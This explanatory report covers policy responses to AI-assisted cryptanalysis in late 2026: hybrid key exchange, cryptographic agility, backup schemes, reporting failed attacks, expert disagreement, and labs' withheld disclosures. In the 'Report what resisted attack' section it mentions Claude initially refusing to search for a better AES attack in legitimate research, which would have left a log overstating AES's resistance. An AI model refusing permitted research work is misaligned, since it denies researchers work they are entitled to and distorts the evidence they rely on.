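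Signatures are a bigger burden. A web server typically sends about five signatures and two public keys to prove its identity. These would total about 14,700 bytes with ML-DSA-44 and about 28,300 with ML-DSA-87, the largest version. Some battery-powered sensors have radios that send no more than a few hundred bytes at a time, so even ML-KEM-512 is awkward for them. The wording "can support" leaves the decision to engineers, who know what their equipment can handle.

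### Use hybrids

A hybrid runs two schemes side by side and derives the final key from both. The most common one on the web pairs ML-KEM-768 with X25519, an elliptic-curve key exchange. It works as follows:

1. The browser creates a fresh key pair for each scheme and sends both public keys, which take up 1,184 + 32 = 1,216 bytes.
2. The server creates its own X25519 key pair and combines its secret key with the browser's public one to get a first shared secret of 32 bytes. It picks a second 32-byte secret and encrypts it with the browser's ML-KEM key.
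3. The server sends back the ML-KEM ciphertext and its X25519 public key, 1,088 + 32 = 1,120 bytes in all.
4. The browser decrypts the ML-KEM secret and computes the X25519 one. Both sides join the two secrets into a 64-byte string and hash it, together with a fingerprint of the messages so far, to produce the AES keys.

An eavesdropper needs all 64 bytes of the string. Someone who has broken only X25519 knows half of it, but the other half still has 2^256 possible values. The same is true for someone who has broken only ML-KEM.

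In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested the post-quantum scheme SIKE in web connections, always in a hybrid with X25519. Researchers broke SIKE in 2022 in about an hour on a single processor core, but X25519 still protected recordings of those connections from anyone without a quantum computer. A hybrid also helps when the mathematics is sound but a programmer has made a mistake. In 2023 researchers found that several Kyber programs leaked information about the secret key through the time they took to do division. The cr.yp.to blog makes this argument for keeping the elliptic-curve half, which it calls a "broadly deployed low-cost mitigation".

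But the usual hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM is no stronger than ML-KEM alone against the attack that CIRG was assessing, because that attack needs a large quantum computer, which could also break X25519. Aaronson had offered the second scheme as a reason for calm, but it helps only against attacks that run on ordinary computers. To survive a practical quantum attack on structured lattices, a hybrid would need two post-quantum schemes from different families, such as ML-KEM and a code-based scheme. CIRG encouraged combinations with "different mathematical foundations" but did not name any, so its wording covers both kinds of hybrid. It would have helped to explain which threat each kind addresses.

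Governments disagree about hybrids. Germany and France have recommended them for years. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has told developers of national security systems that it trusts the new algorithms and will not require hybrids, and Britain's NCSC has warned that hybrids add complexity and lead to a second migration when the older algorithm has to be removed. Uncertainty about regulation could also discourage companies from building products around hybrids. In the forum thread *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Bernstein asked NIST whether its timetable for disallowing elliptic curves would also apply to elliptic curves combined with a post-quantum scheme.

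The objection about complexity is fair for signatures, where a hybrid needs new certificate formats and rules for when one of the two signatures fails. It is weaker for key exchange. X25519 adds 64 bytes to a 2,272-byte exchange, an increase of less than 3 percent, and browsers already contain the code. The second migration would also be easier than the first, because both sides could already work without the old half and would only have to turn it off. Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, recommends hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM now for anything that must stay confidential for years.

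### Make algorithms replaceable

Web browsers are the clearest example of cryptographic agility. When a browser connects to a server, it sends a list of the key exchanges it supports, each identified by a number, and the server picks one. To introduce a new scheme, a standards group assigns it a number, programmers add it to the common software libraries, and browser makers ship it in an automatic update, which reaches most users within weeks. Server operators update on their own schedules. In the meantime, a connection uses the new scheme if both the browser and the server have been updated, and the old one otherwise.

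People tend to put off the last step, switching off the old scheme. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many web connections to use deliberately weak keys from the 1990s, which servers still accepted because nobody had removed them. TLS 1.3, the latest version of the web's encryption protocol, makes this harder by having the server sign a record of the negotiation, but that doesn't help if the attacker can forge the signature.

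Certificates take longer to change than key exchange. A browser trusts a server's certificate because it leads back to a root, a certificate authority's public key that comes installed with the browser or operating system. As Hurst explains, adding a new root only prepares clients for the change. Anyone who can forge certificates under the old root can still fool every browser that accepts it, including those that have added the new one.

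The problem is worst in equipment that nobody can easily update. One example is an electricity meter that will hang on a wall for 20 years. When it starts, code in permanent memory checks the manufacturer's signature on the rest of the software. The manufacturer can send an update with a new key exchange, but it can't change the permanent code, which will keep accepting signatures made with the old algorithm. If someone learns to forge those signatures, they can install their own software on every meter of that model. The only remedy then is to visit each house. A meter designed for agility would have a second signature scheme in its permanent memory from the start, along with a way to retire the first.

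Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that checks a device's software. If the vendor says "you'd have to replace the board", the buyer can still choose another product. He also gives an example of how slowly organizations move even when they have a plan. The US government gave its agencies until December 2009 to sign their entries in the internet's address book, a protection called DNSSEC. Almost 17 years later, NIST could still find unsigned federal domains.

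Agility also creates security risks, because each extra algorithm adds code that can contain mistakes and gives attackers another weak option to target. Some designers therefore avoid algorithm negotiation. The VPN protocol WireGuard has one fixed set of algorithms, and if one of them fails, everyone moves to a new version of the protocol. This still counts as agility in CIRG's sense, because the group asked for schemes that organizations can replace quickly, which doesn't require a product to support many at once.

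### Standardize more kinds of mathematics

ML-KEM was still NIST's only finished post-quantum standard for key exchange in December 2026, so an organization worried about structured lattices had no alternative among NIST's standards. The only thing CIRG "strongly" recommended was that NIST and others prioritize additional public-key systems with diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency".

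The alternatives for key exchange are all larger, as the smallest version of each shows.

| Scheme | What its security rests on | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | Structured lattices | 800 | 768 |
| HQC-1 | Structured codes | about 2,200 | about 4,400 |
| FrodoKEM-640 | Unstructured lattices | 9,616 | 9,720 |
| Classic McEliece 348864 | Codes without the repeating structure | 261,120 | 96 |

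FrodoKEM-640 sends about 12 times as many bytes as ML-KEM-512. The largest Frodo sends 43,152 bytes, almost 14 times as many as ML-KEM-1024. *Warnings regarding cryptosystems*, a page by the team behind the rival lattice design NTRU Prime, gives a ratio of about six because its totals, 3,136 bytes for Kyber and 19,336 for Frodo, match the largest Kyber and the smallest Frodo.

Whether this is too much depends on the application. A server can usually send about ten packets before it has to wait for an acknowledgment. The FrodoKEM-640 ciphertext takes up seven, and the two larger versions would not fit, so each new connection would start with an extra wait. That is a drawback for a web page that loads from 30 servers, but hardly matters for a link between two offices that stays open all day. Efficiency also affects how many people use encryption. Patton and Schwabe's *Prepping for post-quantum*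 credits efficient elliptic-curve cryptography with helping encryption spread across the web after 2013. But CIRG was asking for more choices, and sites that need small keys could keep ML-KEM.

Code-based schemes hide a message by adding errors that only the holder of the secret key can correct. Robert McEliece proposed the first one in 1978. Its modern version, Classic McEliece, has held up very well, but its public key is more than 300 times the size of ML-KEM-512's. NIST instead chose HQC in March 2025 as the backup for ML-KEM and expected to finish the standard in 2027. The standard was still unfinished on December 4, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). HQC also keeps its keys small by using a repeating algebraic pattern, much as ML-KEM does. Nobody has published a quantum attack that exploits HQC's pattern, but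 nobody had published one that exploits ML-KEM's until November 30. FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, which NIST did not choose, are more cautious options, and the international standards body ISO has been working on both.

Signatures were easier to replace because NIST had already standardized SLH-DSA, which is hash-based. Its signatures are slow to produce and take up at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA-44. NIST approved two other hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. They are suitable for signing device software, but a signer who uses the same one-time key twice gives attackers what they need to forge a signature. Hash functions can't replace ML-KEM, because nobody knows how to build a secure and practical public-key exchange from them alone.

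New schemes have a worse security record than old ones. SIKE and HAWK both got far in NIST's process before somebody found a serious weakness, so rushing to standardize could add backups that are less safe than the scheme they back up. A two-scheme hybrid is a good way to reduce this risk, because if the new scheme breaks, the traffic is still as secure as it was with the old one alone.

### Report what resisted attack

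CIRG asked AI labs to work with cryptographers and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, including the methods they used, the systems that held up and the work that went into each attempt. Failed attacks are much of the evidence for a system's security, as Vaikuntanathan had pointed out, but researchers rarely publish them because journals and colleagues have little interest in them.

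A small calculation shows how much the effort matters. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a certain scheme has a weakness within reach of the best AI models. A lab then searches so thoroughly that it would find such a weakness 80 percent of the time, and finds nothing. The chance that the weakness exists drops to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 percent.

If the lab had made a brief attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, the figure would drop only to about 9.1 percent. The lab could accurately report "We found no attack" after either search.

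Anthropic had set a partial example in July by disclosing that one researcher had worked with Claude for a week to develop the HAWK attack. A report of failure would need at least as much detail, as the AES result from the same month shows. If the researcher had accepted Claude's initial refusal to look for a better attack, the log would have listed AES as having resisted a frontier model, even though the model had barely tried.

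Labs have reasons to hesitate before publishing failed attempts. The details can reveal how capable an unreleased model is, and they can save an attacker time by ruling out dead ends. A more awkward problem is that regular reports can give away a finding the lab wants to keep secret. If a lab regularly lists the systems that resisted attack, and one month elliptic curves are missing, readers will guess why. The lab could avoid this by publishing every report after the same long delay, or by giving the full record to outside reviewers in confidence. CIRG did not propose either, but it would be an obvious recipient for the confidential record.

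### What other bodies had echoed by December 6

Government agencies soon repeated the advice to continue the transition, but more urgently. On December 2, NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to accelerate the transition immediately, and the next day NIST asked other organizations to do the same, starting with their high-risk systems. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) lists British and Australian agencies among those urging faster adoption. Britain's NCSC was less urgent than the others. Its head still advised "a measured approach" for most users, according to Otto, and Hurst notes that the agency kept its existing timetable, under which the most important work should be done by the start of 2031. Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027.

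The NSA also supported agility. Otto reports that its advisory treated the ability to replace cryptography as no less important than its strength, and told organizations to list their public-key algorithms and identify equipment they cannot patch. The NSA was ahead of CIRG on security levels, since its rules for national security systems already called for ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. Ryan was more relaxed than any of the agencies and advised those who already use the lattice standards to "do nothing" for now, but also wanted them to prepare for a change of key size or algorithm.

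The other recommendations had less backing. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), on Bruce Schneier's blog, had urged both agility and hybrids that May, after Chen's attack failed, and Hurst and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda both favored hybrids in December 2026. The technology industry's main response was Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed. Its two sentences support moving to NIST's algorithms as soon as possible. It omits the other recommendations, including hybrids, alternatives to structured lattices, and the publication of failed attacks, although three of the signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, run the kind of lab that CIRG was asking to publish such attacks.

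## Bruce Schneier's post and the experts' disagreement

Bruce Schneier published *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) on his blog at 12:45 p.m. New York time on November 30, about five hours before the lattice papers and CIRG's assessment came out. He wrote that he had no inside knowledge, which annoyed him. He inferred from the names on CIRG's list that the group expected results on public-key cryptography more than on symmetric ciphers. The inference was sound, since a group preparing for an attack on AES would have wanted at least one person who specializes in attacking such ciphers. He could have narrowed the prediction further, because a third of the members work mainly on lattices. He also didn't use a better clue, the title of Anthropic's main paper, which had leaked that morning.

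Schneier argued that a publishable result is very different from one that lets somebody read real traffic, and that public-key systems are more exposed to AI than symmetric ones. Among public-key systems, he considered the new lattice schemes easier targets than RSA and Diffie-Hellman (a 1976 key exchange based on discrete logarithms), with elliptic curves somewhere in between. He also argued that the world could adapt if all public-key cryptography failed.

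He supported the first claim by pointing out that cryptographers expect attacks to improve and design ciphers to withstand them. AES-128, for example, scrambles data in 10 rounds. Anthropic's July attack was new enough to publish but worked only on a version with seven rounds, and *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) concludes that it poses no threat to AES.

### Mathematics and muddle

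To explain why symmetric ciphers are safer, Schneier quoted a remark by Ian Cassels, a codebreaker at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. Cassels argued in the second half of the remark that "without the muddle the mathematics can be used against you." Cook had quoted the same remark two days earlier.

A public-key system needs mathematics. In RSA, anyone can encrypt with the public number *N*, but only someone who knows its two prime factors can undo the encryption. This works because the public and secret keys have an exact relationship, and attackers can also use every theorem about that relationship. Shor's quantum attack on RSA depends on one of these theorems.

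A symmetric cipher needs no such relationship, because both sides have the same key and the recipient runs the steps backwards. AES replaces each byte using a table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four, adds part of the key, and repeats. Designers can choose messy steps and add more rounds with little extra computation. In *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* (2018), an essay he quoted at length on November 30, Schneier imagined a version of AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds. He thought it would be secure unless mathematics is fundamentally different from what we understand. Schneier also notes in the essay that doubling the length of an RSA key makes Shor's attack only eight times harder. Adding six bits to a symmetric key would slow a quantum search by the same factor.

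Anthropic's July results are the closest thing to a direct test, because the same model attacked both AES and HAWK, a public-key scheme. According to Aumasson, who designs hash functions, the attack reduced HAWK-512's security from its target of 128 bits to at most 108, and perhaps as few as 81. Full AES lost no security, which he thinks may be the more significant result. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because HAWK was new and AES had survived more than 25 years of attacks.

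MD5 and SHA-1 are counterexamples. Both are hash functions, which Schneier counts among the symmetric algorithms, and both were nearly all muddle, yet people broke them without AI. The muddle did make them easy to replace. SHA-256 already existed when Xiaoyun Wang's team weakened SHA-1, and it did the same job with a longer fingerprint, whereas replacing a broken public-key system may require a new branch of mathematics.

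### Why lattices would fall before factoring

Schneier ranked the public-key systems by how long people have studied them. Mathematicians have worked on factoring for centuries, and cryptographers have relied on it since RSA appeared in 1977. Elliptic-curve cryptography dates from 1985 and lattice cryptography from 1996. Age is only a rough guide, however, since Schneier trusts AES more than these three systems even though it is younger.

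Others had already argued for a different order. In June, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quoted and criticized an argument for using ML-KEM without an elliptic-curve partner. The argument's unnamed proponent wrote that no known attack used the module structure to beat general methods at ML-KEM's sizes, and that Module-LWE has a proof linking random keys to the hardest cases, "something neither RSA nor ECDLP had" (ECDLP is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem). The statement about attacks was still true after November 30, because Anthropic's attack is slower than the general methods at those sizes.

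The history of attacks gives another order, in which elliptic curves look stronger than RSA. Factoring methods have improved so much that an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to match a 256-bit elliptic curve. For well-chosen curves, nobody had published an attack that runs on ordinary computers and beats the general method, which takes about 2^128 steps at 256 bits. But designers responded to this record by choosing short keys for elliptic curves, which leaves less safety margin if somebody finds a faster attack.

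Schneier based his case for the safety of factoring on an argument by Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal. Marlinspike attributes the recent AI results in mathematics to the fact that a language model draws on more specialties than any one person knows and can connect ideas from fields whose experts rarely talk to each other. He thinks factoring offers fewer such connections because the problem is simple to state, everyone in mathematics knows it, and its use in cryptography has given people a strong reason to look for shortcuts. Somebody in an unrelated field who made an advance that helped with factoring would probably notice.

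He was less reassuring on October 10, when he recorded *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)* for the podcast Conversations with Tyler. When asked whether AI mathematics would break cryptography, he said "I don't know." He had asked an acquaintance how many people had worked on the problems AI had just solved, and the acquaintance said "dozens". This encouraged him because he believed more people than that had worked on the problems behind cryptography.

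The argument was plausible in October but weaker by the end of November. The Riemann hypothesis was more famous than factoring, and AI had helped prove it. The speed of matrix multiplication is a closer comparison because the goal there is also a faster algorithm. That problem is easy to state and important to industry, and researchers had worked on it since the late 1960s before OpenAI settled it. Evidently, even famous problems contain some neglected connections, though they may well contain fewer than other problems do.

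### Living without public keys

If public-key cryptography failed completely, two computers that had never been in contact could not agree on a secret key by themselves. Someone who already shared a key with each of them would have to introduce them. Schneier's 2018 essay points out that Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, did this using only symmetric cryptography. In simplified form, it works as follows:

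1. Every user and every service registers with a key server. Each gets a long-term secret key, which only it and the key server know.
2. When Alice wants to read her mail, she asks the key server for a connection to the mail server, and the key server makes up a fresh session key.
3. The key server sends her two copies of the session key, one encrypted with her long-term key and one encrypted with the mail server's.
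4. Alice decrypts her copy and forwards the other to the mail server, which decrypts it. Both now have the session key.

A billion people would need about 5 × 10^17 keys if each pair shared a separate one. With a key server, they would need only a billion, but whoever controls the server can read every message and pose as any user.

Schneier suggests splitting that power among several servers, for example five. Each server *i* sends Alice and the mail server one random piece, *K*ᵢ, and they compute

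*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂ ⊕ *K*₃ ⊕ *K*₄ ⊕ *K*₅,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If each piece is 256 bits long, a spy with four of them still faces 2^256 possible values of *K*. The drawback is that nobody can connect if one server is down. A related technique, secret sharing, lets any three of the five pieces rebuild the key while two reveal nothing, but then a spy needs to corrupt only three servers.

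People would still need to get their first long-term key. The essay suggests registering in person, perhaps at the store that sells you a phone, then using the phone to set up a key for your computer. Mobile networks already do something similar on a large scale with SIM cards, which is why Schneier also cites the GSM phone standard. But GSM encrypts calls only between the phone and the network, so the operator can listen, and the original standard gave phones no way to check that a network was genuine. Later standards fixed the second problem, again with symmetric cryptography.

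Schneier expects forward secrecy to become weaker and far more complex, which would be the biggest technical loss. Web browsers now create fresh key pairs for each connection and then delete them, so someone who steals a server's long-term key next year can't decrypt traffic recorded this year. In the Kerberos example, a thief with Alice's long-term key could decrypt every session key the server ever sent her under it. Alice and the server could replace that key with its hash every day and delete the old one, but they would have to stay synchronized, and a thief could still read everything from the day of the theft onwards. People could also no longer send a private message without trusting a set of key servers, which a court or an intelligence agency might be able to control.

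Signatures would be easier to save, because they can be made from hash functions alone. This matters for the worst case that Marlinspike described in October, in which people could no longer trust updates to their operating systems or connections to their banks. Schneier described a world that had already rebuilt its systems, while Marlinspike described the first days after a collapse, when most devices would still accept only the old signatures. He thought rebuilding would probably take less than five years, because the industry had practiced on the post-quantum transition.

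Schneier writes in his essay that people could fall back on one-time pads if symmetric ciphers were lost, which he considers unimaginable. A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, used once and then destroyed. It is mathematically unbreakable, but somebody has to deliver the keys, so he thinks pads are useless for nearly everything people now do online.

### The case for more pessimism

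Matthew Green, one of CIRG's 21 members, was more worried than Schneier. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), posted on October 14, Schneier described a "rather pessimistic" series of posts by Green about AI's potential to far outdo humans at attacking both public-key and symmetric ciphers. Schneier wrote that he had "stronger faith in the over-engineering cryptographers tend to do" and was trying to write up his reasons.

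Green's July blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), suggests why muddle might not be enough. The HAWK attack used known tools but applied them much more thoroughly, and Green thinks AI attackers are especially good at this. Thoroughness also helps against muddle, since much of the work of attacking a block cipher is a long, tedious search for patterns that survive several rounds. However, Green did not think the July result on AES was much progress, and called it far less interesting than the one on HAWK.

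More evidence came from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks covering six families of algorithms, including block ciphers and hash functions. Its abstract, which Schneier quoted in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), concludes that the answer to whether language models can do cryptanalysis is "increasingly yes". A model can solve some of the tasks without discovering anything new, because they use algorithms with known practical breaks.

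Over-engineering also works better against some attacks than others. A reader commenting on the October post asked whether the safety margin protects against a truly new idea or only against gradual improvements. Differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published around 1990, defeated several ciphers from the 1980s by tracking how small changes in a message spread through a cipher. The older cipher DES held up well because its designers at IBM had discovered the technique in the 1970s, strengthened DES against it and kept it secret. Extra rounds would have helped the other ciphers, but their designers didn't know how many to add.

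Schneier's own statements support Green in one respect. *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026), which Schneier posted on June 2, says that "AI isn't advancing cryptography, but it's changing cybersecurity." Within two months AI had weakened HAWK, and by November 30 he was writing about "superhuman mathematical research techniques". Since he has had to revise his estimate that much in six months, he should allow for having to revise it again.

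But Green also wrote, in a July passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, that there could be no better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, because so many new schemes were still under evaluation. He made two exceptions, that AI might defeat all the hard problems or that we might live in "Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which symmetric cryptography works and public-key cryptography is impossible, which is the situation Schneier plans for in his essay.

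The two men also agree about lattices. Green has bet Filippo Valsorda that ML-KEM-768 will break before the elliptic-curve exchange X25519, with a deadline at the end of 2040. daily.dev lists a main stake of $5,000, payable to charity, and another $1,000 on whether ML-KEM-768 will drop below 128-bit security. In *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, Hall added $1,500 on Valsorda's side. Hall describes the contest as one between quantum computers and mathematicians attacking lattices. That description omits the possibility of an AI-discovered attack on elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers, which became the main topic in December.

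Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another CIRG member, was more interested in testing the systems than in ranking them. In a statement quoted by Knodel, he wrote that the field can't depend on "the hope that our existing assumptions survive AI" and must put considerable resources into attacking them and finding sturdier ones. This is a good answer to Schneier's calm about the worst case. A world without public keys might be livable, but it would take years to build, so it is worth spending a lot now to find out whether we'll need it. Blaze (2026), a veteran cryptographer and no admirer of the AI industry, defended Anthropic's search for such attacks on similar grounds: "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers."

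Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, agreed that attacks make the field stronger. On December 4, she wrote that the foundations were not crumbling and that AI could help establish how much work it really takes to break a system (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She wanted designers to choose key sizes with AI-assisted attacks in mind. She supported careful disclosure but not slower research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries. Her position is hard to apply to a withheld result, because she credits the strength of cryptography largely to open inquiry and independent review, and outsiders can't review an attack they haven't seen. Like Vaikuntanathan, she co-founded Duality Technologies and so has a commercial interest in structured lattices.

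Eli Ben-Sasson came closest to Schneier's ranking. He claimed that AI will find lattices easier to break than hash functions because lattices have more patterns, which is essentially the muddle argument. He did not want to abandon lattices overnight, and asked for a mix of methods that organizations can swap. Relying only on hash functions, which he preferred, would mean giving up public-key exchange and would again lead to a world of key servers.

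### The ranking after one week

| System | Schneier's ranking on November 30 | Public evidence by December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice schemes | Easiest targets | A theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, far too slow to use |
| Elliptic curves | In the middle | An unconfirmed report that P-256 is weaker than designed |
| RSA and Diffie-Hellman | Harder targets | General warnings, with no published attack |
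| Symmetric ciphers | Less exposed than any public-key system | No new attack |

The lattice papers fit Schneier's ranking, since an AI had found a new attack on the systems he considered the easiest targets. But that attack needs a quantum computer, which would reverse the order by breaking all the older public-key systems before ML-KEM. Schneier also had not distinguished structured lattices from unstructured ones, which looked stronger after the papers.

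The withheld findings fit Schneier's ranking less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI said on December 5 that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The weaknesses are probably in an older public-key system, since moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA would not fix a symmetric cipher. If so, AI found something worrying in a system that Schneier had ranked as safer than lattices.

Schneier had already written on December 3, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), that the NSA's advice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, reports that Schneier had also heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers call anything weaker than designed "broken", and that he didn't know the details. If his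 source was right, he had correctly ranked elliptic curves as more exposed than RSA but wrongly ranked them as less exposed than lattices.

The public clues don't confirm it. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms that 256-bit curves were probably in trouble, but Hurst pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance had already favored larger curves. The cryptographer Adam Back made a similar objection on Schneier's blog. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had received a briefing, but his advice was too broad to show whether RSA or elliptic curves are weaker. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces that advice, which was to assume that anything using either one was affected.

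The severity of even a confirmed weakness in P-256 would depend on how much computation an attack required. An attack that cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^110 would be a remarkable research result but useless to a thief, while one that took a week on a large cluster would be an emergency. Mozilla's cryptographers, who had not been told what the discovery was, assumed something in between. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes their view that it could be an "immediate but narrow threat", meaning that well-equipped states might use it against valuable targets. Schneier's distinction between a publishable result and one that breaks real traffic does not clearly cover an attack that only a few governments have the resources to carry out.

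The public evidence is also lopsided. Pimpale predicted in September that dangerous results would stay secret, and so far the labs have published an attack that nobody can use and withheld the ones that worried the government. Lattices may look like the easiest target partly because an attack on them was safe to publish. Neither lab has released how long its models spent on each system or what they failed to break, which outsiders would need to know to compare the systems fairly.

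## The weaknesses that labs reported to the government and withheld

Less than two days after CIRG published its assessment of the lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other weaknesses, in cryptography already in use. Several agencies and companies commented over the next few days, but none named the affected algorithms or gave a date for publishing the details.

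### The warnings of December 2

By early afternoon on Wednesday, December 2, the NSA had told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency had long wanted them to move, but it now also cited new findings, reported to the government by "Frontier SI companies", that affect the security of some of today's cryptography. (SI stands for super intelligence, a term US agencies now use for advanced AI.) The NSA wrote that these findings, alongside the existing concerns about quantum computers, presented a "significant threat".

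The NSA was calmer in a joint statement the same day with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the three agencies as writing that the disclosures "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

The two statements are compatible because the joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. An attack that only a few organizations could run now, or that many could run in a few years, is still possible. The agencies may not have intended such a close reading, but they gave readers little other information.

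The NSA also published guidance for the same systems and their contractors. According to Matishak and Martin, the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies use widely. It suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for equipment that can't yet move to the post-quantum standards. But the NSA did not write that anyone had broken or weakened the methods it wanted removed, and its rules for these systems already excluded them. Otto notes that the agency's existing rules also had an upcoming deadline of January 1. So a reader can't tell which parts of the guidance came from the discoveries and which the NSA would have published anyway.

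The NSA did not identify the companies, the date of the discoveries or the resources an attack would need. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called the warning "quite rare" and said it had surprised him, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

Matishak and Martin wrote that they could not tell whether the government was reacting to the lattice papers, but they pointed to two clues that it wasn't: the NSA referred to several companies, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

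The eight technology companies that backed the government that night supported the guidance in a statement, which Anthropic also published, but did not mention any discovery. Readers could not learn from it that Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries and that Cloudflare had received a briefing, or what the other five companies knew. Cloudflare's Matthew Prince was more open in his own posts. Tsai quotes him as confirming the briefing, calling the matter "a big deal" and adding that he couldn't give all the details yet.

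### NIST and the British agency

NIST published its statement late in the afternoon of December 3. It opened by mentioning "recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA", which made the two subjects look like one. NIST then expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, but only in light of the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, takes that research to be the lattice papers and points out that NIST doesn't seem to address the private disclosures.

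Organizations could use the rest of NIST's statement, which Soghoian summarizes as a promise to reassess how long the older, "quantum-vulnerable" standards will remain adequate and to soon publish a faster timetable for retiring them. Those standards include both RSA and elliptic curves, so the statement does not show where the new problem lies. NIST also did not explain whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

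At least one part of NIST had probably heard more than this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had discussed their progress with the NSA and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Whether the center passed anything on to NIST's cryptographers is not public.

British officials were more direct, confirming a "previously undisclosed discovery" that affected cryptography in use but saying they saw "no immediate threat", according to a December 3 report in The Register that Tsai quotes. That description doesn't fit the lattice papers, which had been public for three days by then. A second government had now confirmed such a discovery, but the public still did not know which algorithm it affected or what an attack would cost.

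### The labs' statement of December 5

On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were the source of the findings the government had referred to in its December 2 warning. Their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models "in recent months" and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, posed no immediate threat to the public, and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

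This ended the confusion between the two sets of results, but it was still unclear whether the companies had found the same weakness or different ones, and whether anybody outside the companies and governments had checked the work. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't verify that because the companies declined to publish exact discovery dates.

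Both companies moved their own migration to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, at most seven months after the statement, with critical systems finishing earlier. The new deadlines give some idea of how seriously they take the problem. But an AI lab is an attractive target for spies, controls much of its own software and can afford the work, so its deadline isn't an estimate of when an attack will become practical for everyone else.

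### Paused research and proposed rules

Two reports on December 6 described a longer and less public history. VandeHei wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. By this account, they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, the findings are theoretical breaks that might become practical for someone with a very large budget. But VandeHei did not identify the sources for this, and the labs' own statement is less specific.

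The government asked the labs to pause the work, partly because it feared that China could steal the results and use them. VandeHei wasn't sure whether all the labs had complied, but Reuters reported the same day, citing two anonymous sources, that all three had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (republished as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Google's research had come to a standstill in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic had paused in October.

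Anthropic still circulated its lattice drafts on November 16 and published them two weeks later. Presumably it had the results before the pause, or the pause did not cover them.

Reuters' main news was that the NSA had proposed rules for future work:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography research.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
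- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely the NSA planned to apply them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, defended the government's role in a podcast that day, calling encryption "a little bit of special case". He thought the government was right to decide how such research was done and "who sees what when".

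Private employees on classified contracts commonly hold clearances, but scientists rarely need one to do theoretical work. Reuters compared the plan to the controls of the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Daniel J. Bernstein, later a leading critic of ML-KEM, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code counted as speech, and the government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

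The first-look proposal has an even closer precedent. In 1981 a study group of academics and government representatives recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask authors to withhold material but could not require it. If the new rules were binding, the NSA would have more control over research than it did under that arrangement.

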